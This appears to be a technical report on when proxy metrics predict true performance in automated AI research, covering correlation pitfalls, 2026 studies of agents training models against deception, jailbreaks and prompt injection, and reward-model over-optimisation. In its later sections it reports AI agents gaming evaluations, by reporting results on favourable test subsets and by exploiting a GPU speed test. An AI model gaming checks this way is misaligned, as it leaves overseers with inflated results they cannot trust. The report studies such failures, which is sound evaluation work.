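A sample with too many extreme candidates makes the correlation look stronger than it is. If auditing mostly the best and worst candidates doubles the proxy's spread, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.76. Sampling evenly across the range of scores, as recommended earlier for the scatter plot, can have the same effect. To estimate the correlation for the full list, the team can adjust for each candidate's chance of being sampled, as it would for the best-of-n curve.

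### One or two extreme candidates

A single very bad candidate can make a useless proxy look good. Suppose nine candidates show no correlation at all, and a tenth is five standard deviations below their average on both scores. The correlation across all ten is 0.71, and it rises to 0.91 if the tenth is ten standard deviations below, even though the proxy only distinguishes the tenth candidate from the rest.

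Rank-based statistics reduce this effect but don't remove it. In the same example, the Spearman correlation rises from 0 to 0.27, however bad the tenth candidate is. Pairwise accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, because the proxy orders half of the original 36 pairs correctly and the bad candidate adds nine easy pairs, all of which it orders correctly.

Mathur and colleagues found striking cases of this in the 2019 translation results. The table shows Pearson correlations between metrics and human ratings:

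| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 agreed almost perfectly with human judges across the 22 English–German systems, but that agreement vanished when two outliers were removed. In the English–Russian data, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one very poor system, and that alone produced a strong negative correlation. Removing an outlier can also hide a metric's mistake, as in the Gujarati–English row, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the result without outliers.

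They looked for outliers in the human ratings alone, because a candidate with a normal rating and a strange metric score is evidence about the metric. Their rule uses medians:

spread = 1.483 × median distance from the median

An outlier is any candidate more than 2.5 spreads from the median. If six candidates have true gains of 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and −10, the median is 11.5 and the spread is about 2.2, so the last candidate is almost ten spreads away. A cutoff of 2.5 ordinary standard deviations from the mean would not flag that candidate, because it inflates the standard deviation so much that it lies only about two standard deviations below the mean.

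The organisers of WMT have changed how they evaluate metrics several times. In 2014 they moved from Spearman to Pearson, because Spearman heavily penalised metrics for reversing the order of systems of almost equal quality. In 2021 they switched to pairwise accuracy, which, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* explains, made outliers less influential but again ignored the size of the differences. They brought Pearson back in 2023 as part of a combined score, and *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) objected that one of the datasets had only 12 systems. In 2024 they adopted soft pairwise accuracy. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) still uses it as the main measure and reports Pearson correlations in an appendix.

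Extreme proxy scores can also leave a large study with very little information. Provenzano measures this with an effective number of experiments, where d is an experiment's distance from the average effect on the proxy:

effective number = (Σd²)² / Σd⁴

For a typical proxy, the effective number of experiments was only ten, compared with the actual 262. The same formula gives 5.6 for the ten-run example, but it would give 1.5 if the winner's proxy gain were 30 instead of 10.

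### Mixing groups that differ

Suppose a team tests two families of training methods, with three methods in each. The numbers are invented:

| Family | Gap closed on the benchmarks | Reduction in deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10% | 8 |
| Simple | 20% | 6 |
| Simple | 30% | 4 |
| Combined | 50% | 18 |
| Combined | 60% | 16 |
| Combined | 70% | 14 |

The correlation is 0.76 across all six methods but −1 within each family. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. A team that relied on the benchmarks would correctly choose the combined family but then pick the worst method in it. The pooled correlation is useful for choosing a family, and the within-family correlation for choosing a method.

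Time can create the same pattern, as it did when Chen and colleagues compared the complexity of their agents' methods with the methods' benchmark scores. Both rose during a run, but the correlation was weaker or reversed among methods from the same stage. A language model graded each method's complexity from 1 to 100 based on its written description. A single standard training step would get 15 or less, and a method with six or more interacting parts would get above 80.

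A partial correlation removes the straight-line effect of time, here the order in which the methods appeared:

partial r = (r − a × b) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here r is the correlation between complexity and score, and a and b are their correlations with order. With invented values of 0.45 for r, 0.7 for a and 0.6 for b, the partial correlation is only 0.05. Almost all the apparent relationship is there because complexity and score both rose during the run.

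Controlling for time can also remove a real effect. If scores rose partly because agents made their methods more complex, controlling for time would hide some of that effect. In the alignment project, though, more complex methods scored little or no better than simpler ones from the same stage, so there is little evidence that asking agents for more complicated methods would have helped.

Combining different tasks or models can also distort the correlation. The project studied ten alignment failures using five different models, and the typical training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. A correlation between training-set size and score across all ten would partly reflect which failures were easier to fix. Chen and colleagues instead calculated the correlation separately for each failure. For seven of the ten, the rank correlation was between −0.12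 and 0.11. It was 0.64 for power seeking and 0.66 for hallucination, but the best tenth of hallucination methods used only about 4% more data than the worst tenth.

In machine translation, difficult sentences can get low scores from both humans and metrics whichever system translates them, which raises a pooled correlation. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), WMT traditionally computed the correlation among translations of the same sentence and then averaged over sentences. It pooled all translations in 2021, and in 2022 it reported both versions along with a third that grouped translations by system. An alignment team could similarly give every candidate the same audit scenarios and compare scores within each scenario.

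### Checks to run on existing logs

The checks for noise need two separate measurements, A and B, of both scores for each candidate. If the logs contain only one measurement but include results for individual test questions, the team can split the questions at random into two halves. Each half is noisier than the whole test, so the team needs the formula for averaging, with k = 2, to get the reliability of the full score. If the team wants to check for luck from the random seed, A and B must come from two separately trained models.

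| Possible distortion | What to compute | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each score | The correlation between A and B, once for the proxy and once for the true score | These are the two reliabilities. The square root of their product is roughly the highest correlation that independent noise would allow. |
| Shared noise | The correlation of proxy A with true score A, then of proxy A with true score B | If the correlation is clearly higher when both scores come from A, the scores share noise. |
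| Narrow range | The correlation and slope for all candidates, then for the top third by proxy score | If the correlation falls but the slope stays about the same, the narrow range may be the whole explanation. |
| Extreme candidates | The correlation with each candidate left out in turn, then with all outliers left out | If leaving out one or two candidates would change the decision, report the results with and without them. |
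| Mixed groups | The correlation after subtracting each group's average from both scores, with candidates grouped by method family, then by model, then by stage of the run | If the correlation shrinks or changes sign, differences between groups produced much of it. |

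## What have automated research projects found when they checked more than the winner?

Several automated research projects from 2026 measured the true score of more than one candidate. In most of them, the proxy separated bad candidates from decent ones but was much less useful for choosing among the good ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how many candidates each project scored and how independent those candidates were.

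### Ten alignment failures

The deception project described earlier was part of a study in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more cautious in its conclusions than the first version of the paper. Chen and colleagues dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, such as those that public benchmarks already measure. The first version said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The new version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and no longer calls them objective. The main results are the same in both.

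For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or on separate parts of one benchmark. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the questions provoked the behaviour. They also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9, which left room for improvement and excluded tests that a model might fail only because it lacked the ability.

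The geometric mean makes it hard to win by doing well on only some of the benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third has an ordinary average of 63%, but its geometric mean is only 43%. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three benchmarks gets 60% on both measures, so it ranks higher by geometric mean.

Each method also had to pass a check on general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following. A model failed only if its 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's, so its score could drop by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that a model's capabilities are unchanged.

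In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the user and the judge. The audits tested for the same failure as the benchmarks but shared none of their scenarios or formats. Each failure had its own grading guide. For harmful requests, a score of 1 meant a clear refusal, and 8 to 10 meant concrete help.

### Auditing the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception and four for prompt injection, chosen by percentile as described earlier. The audit used 100 three-turn conversations per method. For deception, the methods meant to represent the 50th and 100th percentiles were at the 54th and 99th, because they had already selected the top one using the held-out benchmark.

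| Position on the leaderboard | Deception audit (lower is safer) | Prompt injection audit (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated weak methods from strong ones well. They ranked all six pairs of prompt injection methods, and five of the six pairs of deception methods, in the same order as the audit. The method in the middle of each leaderboard improved about as much as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method gained 6.2 points over the untrained model and the winner gained 6.6. On deception, the middle method gained slightly more than the winner.

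A method with a small gain on the proxy could also make the model worse. The weakest deception method improved on all three parts of the benchmark, but its audit result was significantly worse than the untrained model's. A team that accepted every method with a positive benchmark gain would have accepted it.

The evidence that the relationship flattens at the top is weaker. The middle deception method scored 5.42 ± 0.64 and the winner 5.65 ± 0.61, where lower is better. The difference of 0.23 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.88, so the winner could be 1.1 points worse than the middle method or 0.65 points better. A 0.65-point improvement would matter, because the middle method improved on the untrained model by only about 2.1 points.

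In the main text, Chen and colleagues say that audit results improve as benchmark performance rises. Their data support this for the lower half of the leaderboard. In the appendix, they treat the upper half as an open question because they audited few methods.

### Why the top might look flat

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may have a ceiling, so that once a method does well on them, raising its score further changes nothing that an open-ended audit would detect. The best methods may already make the audited models about as safe as they can get, since both models have only about two billion parameters and each method had only half an hour of training. Or the improvement in the audit may not flatten, and may instead depend on the logarithm of the benchmark score.

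Under the logarithmic explanation, each doubling of the benchmark score brings the same improvement in the audit. Suppose the four methods had closed 5%, 20%, 60% and 80% of the benchmark gap. Going from 5% to 20% takes two doublings, from 20% to 60% about 1.6, and from 60% to 80% only about 0.4. The final step would then bring about a tenth of the total improvement, even though the relationship was the same throughout. In the prompt injection audits, the final step brought 0.4 of the 5.7 points between the weakest method and the winner, or about 7%.

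Another experiment in the same paper is evidence against the floor, at least for power seeking. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for that failure, but let agents train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. The new winner matched the earlier winner's benchmark score and was far safer in the audits, so the earlier winner was not close to the safest behaviour the model could reach.

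They also repeated the search for sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The new winner had the higher benchmark score but did worse in the audits, and was only slightly better than the untrained model. Neither comparison supports using small differences in benchmark score to choose between leading methods. They ran only one new search for each failure, though, so the results may not be typical.

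More audits would help show whether the top of the leaderboard is flat. Chen and colleagues could audit another 20 deception methods from its upper half, which would take 2,000 conversations, and compare the average of the top ten with the average of the other ten. Audit noise alone would give that difference a margin of error of about 0.28 points, and real differences between methods would widen it. A weak correlation among these 20 methods would not settle the question, because restricting the range of scores can weaken a correlation by itself.

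Determining whether the audit results were limited by the benchmarks or by the model and training budget would require new searches. If adding different benchmarks improved the results, the original benchmarks were probably the limit. If larger models or longer training improved the results with the same benchmarks, the limit was probably the model or the training budget.

### Training against a single benchmark

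Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks because they suspected that a gain on one might not carry over to the others. The prompt injection example given earlier confirmed this, as did a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model help with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Three teams of eight agents each worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini. Each team optimised a different test of whether a model refuses harmful requests: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. Together they trained and scored 453 methods, of which 405 passed the checks. A typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team, each measured on the team's own benchmark.

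Chen and colleagues then tested only each team's winner, using three benchmarks the team had not optimised for. For every team, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One score rose and two fell.

The main jailbreak search is a useful comparison because it used the same model. Its agents optimised scores on HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench, and the top method also improved on StrongREJECT, which the agents had never seen. This suggests that using several kinds of attack made the proxy better, although the comparison covers only a few winners.

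The results of the jailbreak experiment also depended heavily on the rules for rejecting candidates. As in the Petri experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of the harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

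### About 200 programs written in one attempt

In the preprint *The Little Scientist*, independent researcher Smith scored many more candidates, but on only one task and with one language model, GLM-4.7. The model wrote programs to find the short DNA patterns where certain proteins attach. Smith scored each program by how well the patterns it found distinguished DNA that binds a protein from DNA that doesn't. A true score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

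The proxy covered 15 synthetic examples. The true score used real data for 53 proteins, with random stretches of the human genome as the non-binding DNA. Smith had the model write each program in one attempt, without feedback, and measured both scores for 197 programs. Of these, 114 came from a prompt that set out the steps of the scientific method, and 83 came from a simpler prompt.

Over most of the range, programs with higher proxy scores also had higher true scores. This relationship no longer held near a proxy score of 0.87, about the highest that any of these programs reached. In the pool from the longer prompt, the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the real data. Among all 197 programs, the one with the best true score (0.876) had a proxy score of only 0.80, less than one standard deviation above average.

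Smith also drew random groups of programs and recorded the true score of the program with the highest proxy score in each group. In the pool from the longer prompt, this true score fell as the groups grew. Smith concludes that selection alone can cause the failure, even if no agent has revised its work to raise the proxy.

That conclusion depends on a single bad program. If you draw 57 of the 114 programs without repeats, the group will include the bad one half the time, and whenever it is included, it is selected. In the other pool, which had no such program, the true score rose with group size and then levelled off. The experiment therefore shows that selection alone can be harmful, but not how often.

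Runs in which agents kept revising their programs provide more evidence of decline. The run mentioned earlier, whose true score ended at 0.699, had the steepest fall Smith measured, but Smith found a similar problem in other systems that evolve programs over many generations. Their final programs had proxy scores of about 1.0 but scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on real data, or returned no patterns. Programs from the middle of the same runs did much better.

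Comparing versions of the agent also shows that a higher proxy score could fail to predict a higher score on real data. Smith tested ten versions, with ten runs planned for each. The simplest version gave the model little more than the problem, the scoring interface and its last attempt. The best proxy score in each run averaged 0.89 for this version and 0.80 for the version with every step of the scientific method, the lowest average of the ten. But on real data, the best program from the simplest version scored 0.874, and the best from the full version scored 0.877.

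The program with the highest true score in the study, 0.882, came from one of the evolutionary systems, in a run whose proxy score never exceeded 0.84. Each of these top true scores is the best of many, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. But there is no sign that the large lead on the proxy carried over to the true score.

An earlier search by Smith, which used real data for 15 proteins as its proxy, had a better outcome. It produced an algorithm that beat STREME, a standard tool, by 0.039 across 132 proteins, and by 0.040 when Smith left out the 15 proteins used in the search. The improvement carried over to other proteins, although this tests only the algorithm that Smith chose.

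### Agents that write their own tests

In the projects described so far, people chose the proxy. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI model writes it. The model interviewed a simulated customer, then built an AI agent for a business task, such as checking invoices or helping airline passengers, and wrote a test for the agent. It then revised the agent, keeping a new version only if it scored higher on that test.

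That self-grade was the proxy, and the true score was performance on new cases the model had not seen. Srivastava and colleagues measured both scores at 24 revision steps by Claude Opus 4.8, drawn from 13 of its 21 builds (a build is one complete attempt at creating an agent). They left out the other eight because the self-grade had reached its maximum at the first step.

| Task | Revision steps | Average gain on self-grade (points) | Average gain on new cases (points) |
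|---|---|---|---|
| Customer call records | 6 | +20.6 | +8.9 |
| Airline service | 7 | +37.4 | +6.0 |
| Presentation slides | 3 | +7.2 | +0.6 |
| Bank customer service | 4 | −8.6 | +0.5 |
| Questions about sales data | 2 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Invoice checking | 1 | +54.9 | 0.0 |
| Compliance review | 1 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| All tasks (average per build) | 24 | +16.9 | +3.2 |

When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction in ten of 11 steps. In another six steps, the self-grade rose but the true score did not change. Srivastava and colleagues count these six as errors, so they report that the self-grade was right in ten of 17 steps, or 59%. In the remaining seven steps, the self-grade fell or stayed flat.

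Two scores can agree in ten out of 11 steps simply because both usually improve. If each rose 80% of the time, independently of the other, they would agree in 68% of steps on average, and in at least ten out of 11 about 9% of the time. Steps within the same build may also be related.

The size of the improvement was much less reliable than its direction. Only about a fifth of the average gain on the self-grade appeared on new cases. The tests the models wrote were often too easy and too small. Across all the AI models in the study, 86 of 132 builds reached a nearly perfect self-grade, 26 of them before any revisions. The typical test had only seven or eight cases, so if each case is marked right or wrong, getting one more right raises the grade by about 13 points.

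It is also unclear whether revising an agent against such a test was worthwhile overall. Adding this stage lowered Claude Opus 5's overall score from 55.7% to 44.7% in the researchers' own system, but raised it from 51.7% to 59.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These figures use the lowest score from three builds for each test case, and a build that produces no usable agent counts as zero on every case, so one failed build can change the result considerably.

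### A more favourable result

A proxy built from many different tasks did better in a project at Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's code. The system runs each new version on a fixed set of research and engineering tasks, using the average score as the proxy, and keeps the version if its average is the best so far.

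The main run lasted eight days and accepted seven of the 99 rewrites it tried, and the proxy score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions of the agent on four outside benchmarks: the original, the version from step 47, and the final accepted version, from step 85. Both later versions beat the original on all four benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used to select them.

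The proxy was less successful at distinguishing the two improved versions. The final version did better on two benchmarks and the step-47 version on the other two, so the proxy ranked them correctly on only two of the four, no better than chance. Across all pairs of versions and all benchmarks, the proxy was right in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both errors were between the improved versions.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agents exploited a flawed measurement. The agents tried to speed up small GPU programs, and the researchers then put these programs into real training code to see how much of the speed-up remained. By their measure, the original agent had exploited the speed test in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 39% for the step-47 version and 32% for the final one. The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for exploiting the test less, though the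 gap between the two later versions is only about three cases.

The system used several safeguards that may explain the better results. Agents could see scores on one set of data while they worked, but the system graded them on another. Each agent had the same budget and ran several times on every task. The researchers did not remove these safeguards one by one, so it isn't clear which mattered. All three tested versions also came from the same run.

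### What final submissions can't show

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. The agents worked with training and validation data, and a separate agent scored their final submissions on test data they had never seen. On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published result. The study covers many subjects, but it provides no information about the shape of the relationship between improvement on the proxy and improvement on the true score.

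That result is less striking because it takes the best of four attempts on each benchmark. If each agent had been equally likely to do better or worse, there would still have been about a one in four chance that each of the 20 benchmarks had at least one success. The agents' average improvements (4.4% to 10.4%) are better evidence of progress. But Zhong and colleagues have only the final submissions, so they can't show whether versions with higher validation scores also had higher test scores.

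Their study does show why the true score needs protection. In a pilot, agents given the original code and data gamed the evaluation in five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set. After the researchers hid the test data and separated scoring from the search, an auditing agent found no such cases.

However, hidden test data can't reveal every weakness in a metric. The largest improvement, 64.4%, was on a task about electricity networks. Claude Opus achieved it partly by adding a version of the evaluation metric to the training loss. The gain held on new data, but the test used the same metric, so it doesn't show whether the predictions improved in ways the metric doesn't measure.

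### Comparing the designs

| Study | Candidates with a true score | Independent runs | True score | Shape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, leaderboard audit | 8 methods | One search for each of 2 failures | 100 Petri audits per method | Large gains up to the middle, then little or no clear gain |
| Chen and colleagues, jailbreak tests | 3 winners | 3 teams | Benchmarks that the team did not optimise | Almost no average gain; the design can't show a slope |
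| Smith, one-attempt programs | 197 programs | Each program separate, from 2 prompts | Real data for 53 proteins | Rising over most of the range, with one severe failure at the top of one pool |
| Smith, repeated revision | 256 saved programs | About 100 | Real data for 53 proteins | A fall near the top of the proxy's range in some runs |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Versions from 24 revision steps | 13 builds | New cases of the same tasks | Usually the same direction, but much smaller gains |
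| Srikanth and colleagues | 3 versions | 1 | 4 outside benchmarks | Both later versions better than the first, with no consistent order between them |
| Zhong and colleagues | Final submissions only | 4 agents on each of 20 benchmarks | Hidden test data | Average gains; the design can't show a slope |

Smith scored the most candidates, but the true score was the same kind of measurement as the proxy, applied to more realistic data. The Petri audits differ more from the proxy because they replace fixed questions with open conversation, but they cover only eight methods, and the same language model both plays the user and scores the conversation. Chen and colleagues could audit more methods without running another search, because their system saved the code for every method it scored and retraining one takes about half an hour.

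## Does the relationship hold when optimisation gets stronger?

A plot of proxy scores against true scores covers only the candidates produced so far. Stronger optimisation can produce candidates outside the plotted range, where the relationship may no longer hold, a failure known as extremal Goodhart.

Stronger optimisation also finds mistakes that were too rare to appear on the plot. Suppose the proxy badly overrates one candidate in a thousand. A random sample of 100 candidates has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the plot usually won't show the problem. A search through 10,000 candidates will turn up about ten, and the proxy may rank them above all the good ones.

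Most of the evidence on this question comes from reward models, because researchers can optimise against them as hard as they like and measure the true score at every stage.

### Reward models and distance from the starting model

A reward model is a language model that gives an answer a single score instead of writing text. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has picked the better one. In the usual method, the scores r₁ and r₂ predict the choice like this:

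probability that answer 1 is preferred = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then use the reward model's score as the proxy metric when they improve another language model, often called the policy.

Researchers can optimise against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one to use. The policy doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy.

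Researchers often measure the strength of optimisation by how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and q is the new probability, then:

KL = sum over all answers of q × log(q / p)

KL is zero if the model hasn't changed. If a model goes from writing long answers 10% of the time to writing them 90% of the time, but is otherwise the same, the KL is about 1.76. For best-of-n sampling, KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n sampling therefore needs a very large number of answers to reach a high KL.

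### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, gave the first careful measurements of how the true score changes as optimisation proceeds. Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true score. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

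The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of KL:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

For both curves, α describes the benefit of optimisation and β how quickly that benefit wears off. Each combination of method and reward model has its own values of α and β. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, so setting the slope to zero gives the position of the peak.

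| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

The early part of the curve is a poor guide to what happens later. In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-4 sampling gains 0.67 and best-of-16 gains 0.99, so a team that stopped there would see steady progress. The gain peaks at 1.25, with about 1,400 answers per prompt. At 60,000 answers it is still 1.16, so even a very large search loses little. Reinforcement learning can reach large distances much more easily.

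The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was milder. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

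Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to stop the policy from moving too far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not give a better gold score at any given KL, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

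Retraining the reward model on fresh answers during training could help more. If α and β stay the same after each retraining and the distances add up, retraining k times adds β × d × log k to the gold gain and moves the peak to k times the original distance. The researchers derived this formula but did not test it, and they expected it to fail when k is large.

### How far the 2022 result generalises

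The true score has also risen and then fallen with other models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used a high-quality reward model as a synthetic true score. When they trained against weaker reward models for long enough, the true score levelled off early and in some cases fell.

Khalaf and colleagues also found other curve shapes, so the decline isn't inevitable. In a simple case Wahi gives, a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing from more of them never lowers the expected true score. A proxy's errors matter only if they change which answers it ranks highest.

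The 2022 curves also leave out some sources of failure. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiments can't show what happens when people's judgements differ from what they want. Reward models tend to make similar mistakes, so a gold model may miss errors that people would notice. The researchers did not expect their models, which were from the GPT-3 generation, to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

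### When very large errors are possible

The decline in the curves may depend on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If the noise is normally distributed, the shrinkage formula implies that stricter selection always raises the expected true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same result and concludes that such noise can't have caused the decline. The researchers attributed it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward models' training data.

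*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) argues that the effect of stronger optimisation depends on the tail of the error, which is how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is independent of the true score and has a light tail, stronger optimisation keeps raising the true score. If the error has a heavy tail, the gain in true score can disappear.

A calculation with two invented proxies shows the difference. Each proxy equals the true score plus an independent error, and the true score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For the light-tailed proxy, the error follows the same kind of bell curve. For the heavy-tailed proxy, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number z with probability 1/z³. The table gives the average true score of the candidates each proxy ranks highest, in standard deviations above the mean.

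| Candidates kept | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| Top one in a million | 3.50 | 0.03 |

Across all candidates, the heavy-tailed proxy has the higher correlation with the true score, 0.76 compared with 0.71. It is also slightly better for choosing the top 10%. But under strict selection it becomes almost useless, because nearly every candidate with an extreme proxy score has an extreme error. A true score of 10 is practically impossible in this example, while an error of 10 occurs in one candidate in a thousand.

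A limit on KL doesn't solve the problem. Suppose answers with errors above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the starting model, and a policy raises that probability to 0.1%. The KL is only about 0.03, less than for best-of-2 sampling, yet the average proxy score rises by at least 1,000. The other 99.9% of the policy's answers are as good as before. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, the same change would require a KL of about 500 million.

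The argument assumes that the error is independent of the true score. If the largest errors occur on bad answers, the true score can fall below its starting level instead of returning to it. The argument also assumes that the error has a heavier tail than the true score. If exceptionally good candidates are more common than exceptionally large errors, strict selection will mostly find good candidates. Finally, the gain can vanish completely only if the error has no upper limit, and the error on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100% does have one.

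A correlation from a modest sample gives little information about the tail, because the sample is least likely to contain the errors that matter most there. Checking the true scores of the few candidates with the highest proxy scores is more informative. If their proxy scores are far above the other candidates' but their true scores are ordinary, large proxy errors probably explain their high ranking.

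### One proxy under three optimisers

Even when scores can't go above 1, rare errors can ruin a proxy that correlates very well with the true score. Wahi shows this with a model small enough to calculate exactly, with only five possible outputs. Each output has a true score and a score on each of two proxies.

| Output | Probability under the starting model | True score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
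| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is almost right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Over outputs drawn from the starting model, its correlation with the true score is 0.93. A team that checked it on an ordinary sample would have every reason to trust it. The best-of-n results follow from the formula for the favourite:

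| Outputs to choose from (n) | Average score on proxy A | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

As n rises to 8, choosing by the proxy more than doubles the true score. With 100 outputs to choose from, the pool almost always contains d or e, and choosing by the same proxy gives a lower true score than no selection.

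Wahi compares best-of-n with two other ways of optimising against the same proxy. The first, which stands in for training the model's weights, can change the probability of each output freely but is penalised for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty shrinks, the true score rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tested. The second, which stands in for rewriting a prompt, has a single setting that shifts probability from a towards e in fixed proportions. Wahi caps this setting, and the true score at the cap is 0.60.

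So with proxy A, an evaluation at the end of each search would find a large improvement with the prompt-like method, a smaller one with the training-like method and a severe loss with best-of-n. The prompt-like method did well because of its cap. If Wahi had let it go further, it would also have ended up producing almost nothing but e, so the result doesn't mean that prompts are safer.

Proxy B mis-scores the most common output. All three methods lower the true score when they optimise it, and even best-of-2 sampling cuts it from 0.31 to 0.18. The prompt-like method, which was the safest with proxy A, ends with a true score of 0.04. But a team could have caught proxy B's error before optimising, because the proxy's correlation with the true score is −0.43 over the starting model's outputs. Proxy A is more dangerous because it passes that correlation check.

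The example also shows why we can't use KL to decide how far it is safe to optimise. Wahi proves that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, then moving a distance KL from the starting model can change the average error by at most M × √(KL/2). This limit is about 0.31 × M for best-of-2 and 0.96 × M for best-of-16. The second figure is nearly the full range, so the limit rules out very little. A larger KL also doesn't always mean a larger error. In another of Wahi's examples, the proxy overstates the true score less for a policy with a KL of 0.28 than for one with a KL of 0.01, because the first policy moved away from the overrated output and the second moved towards it.

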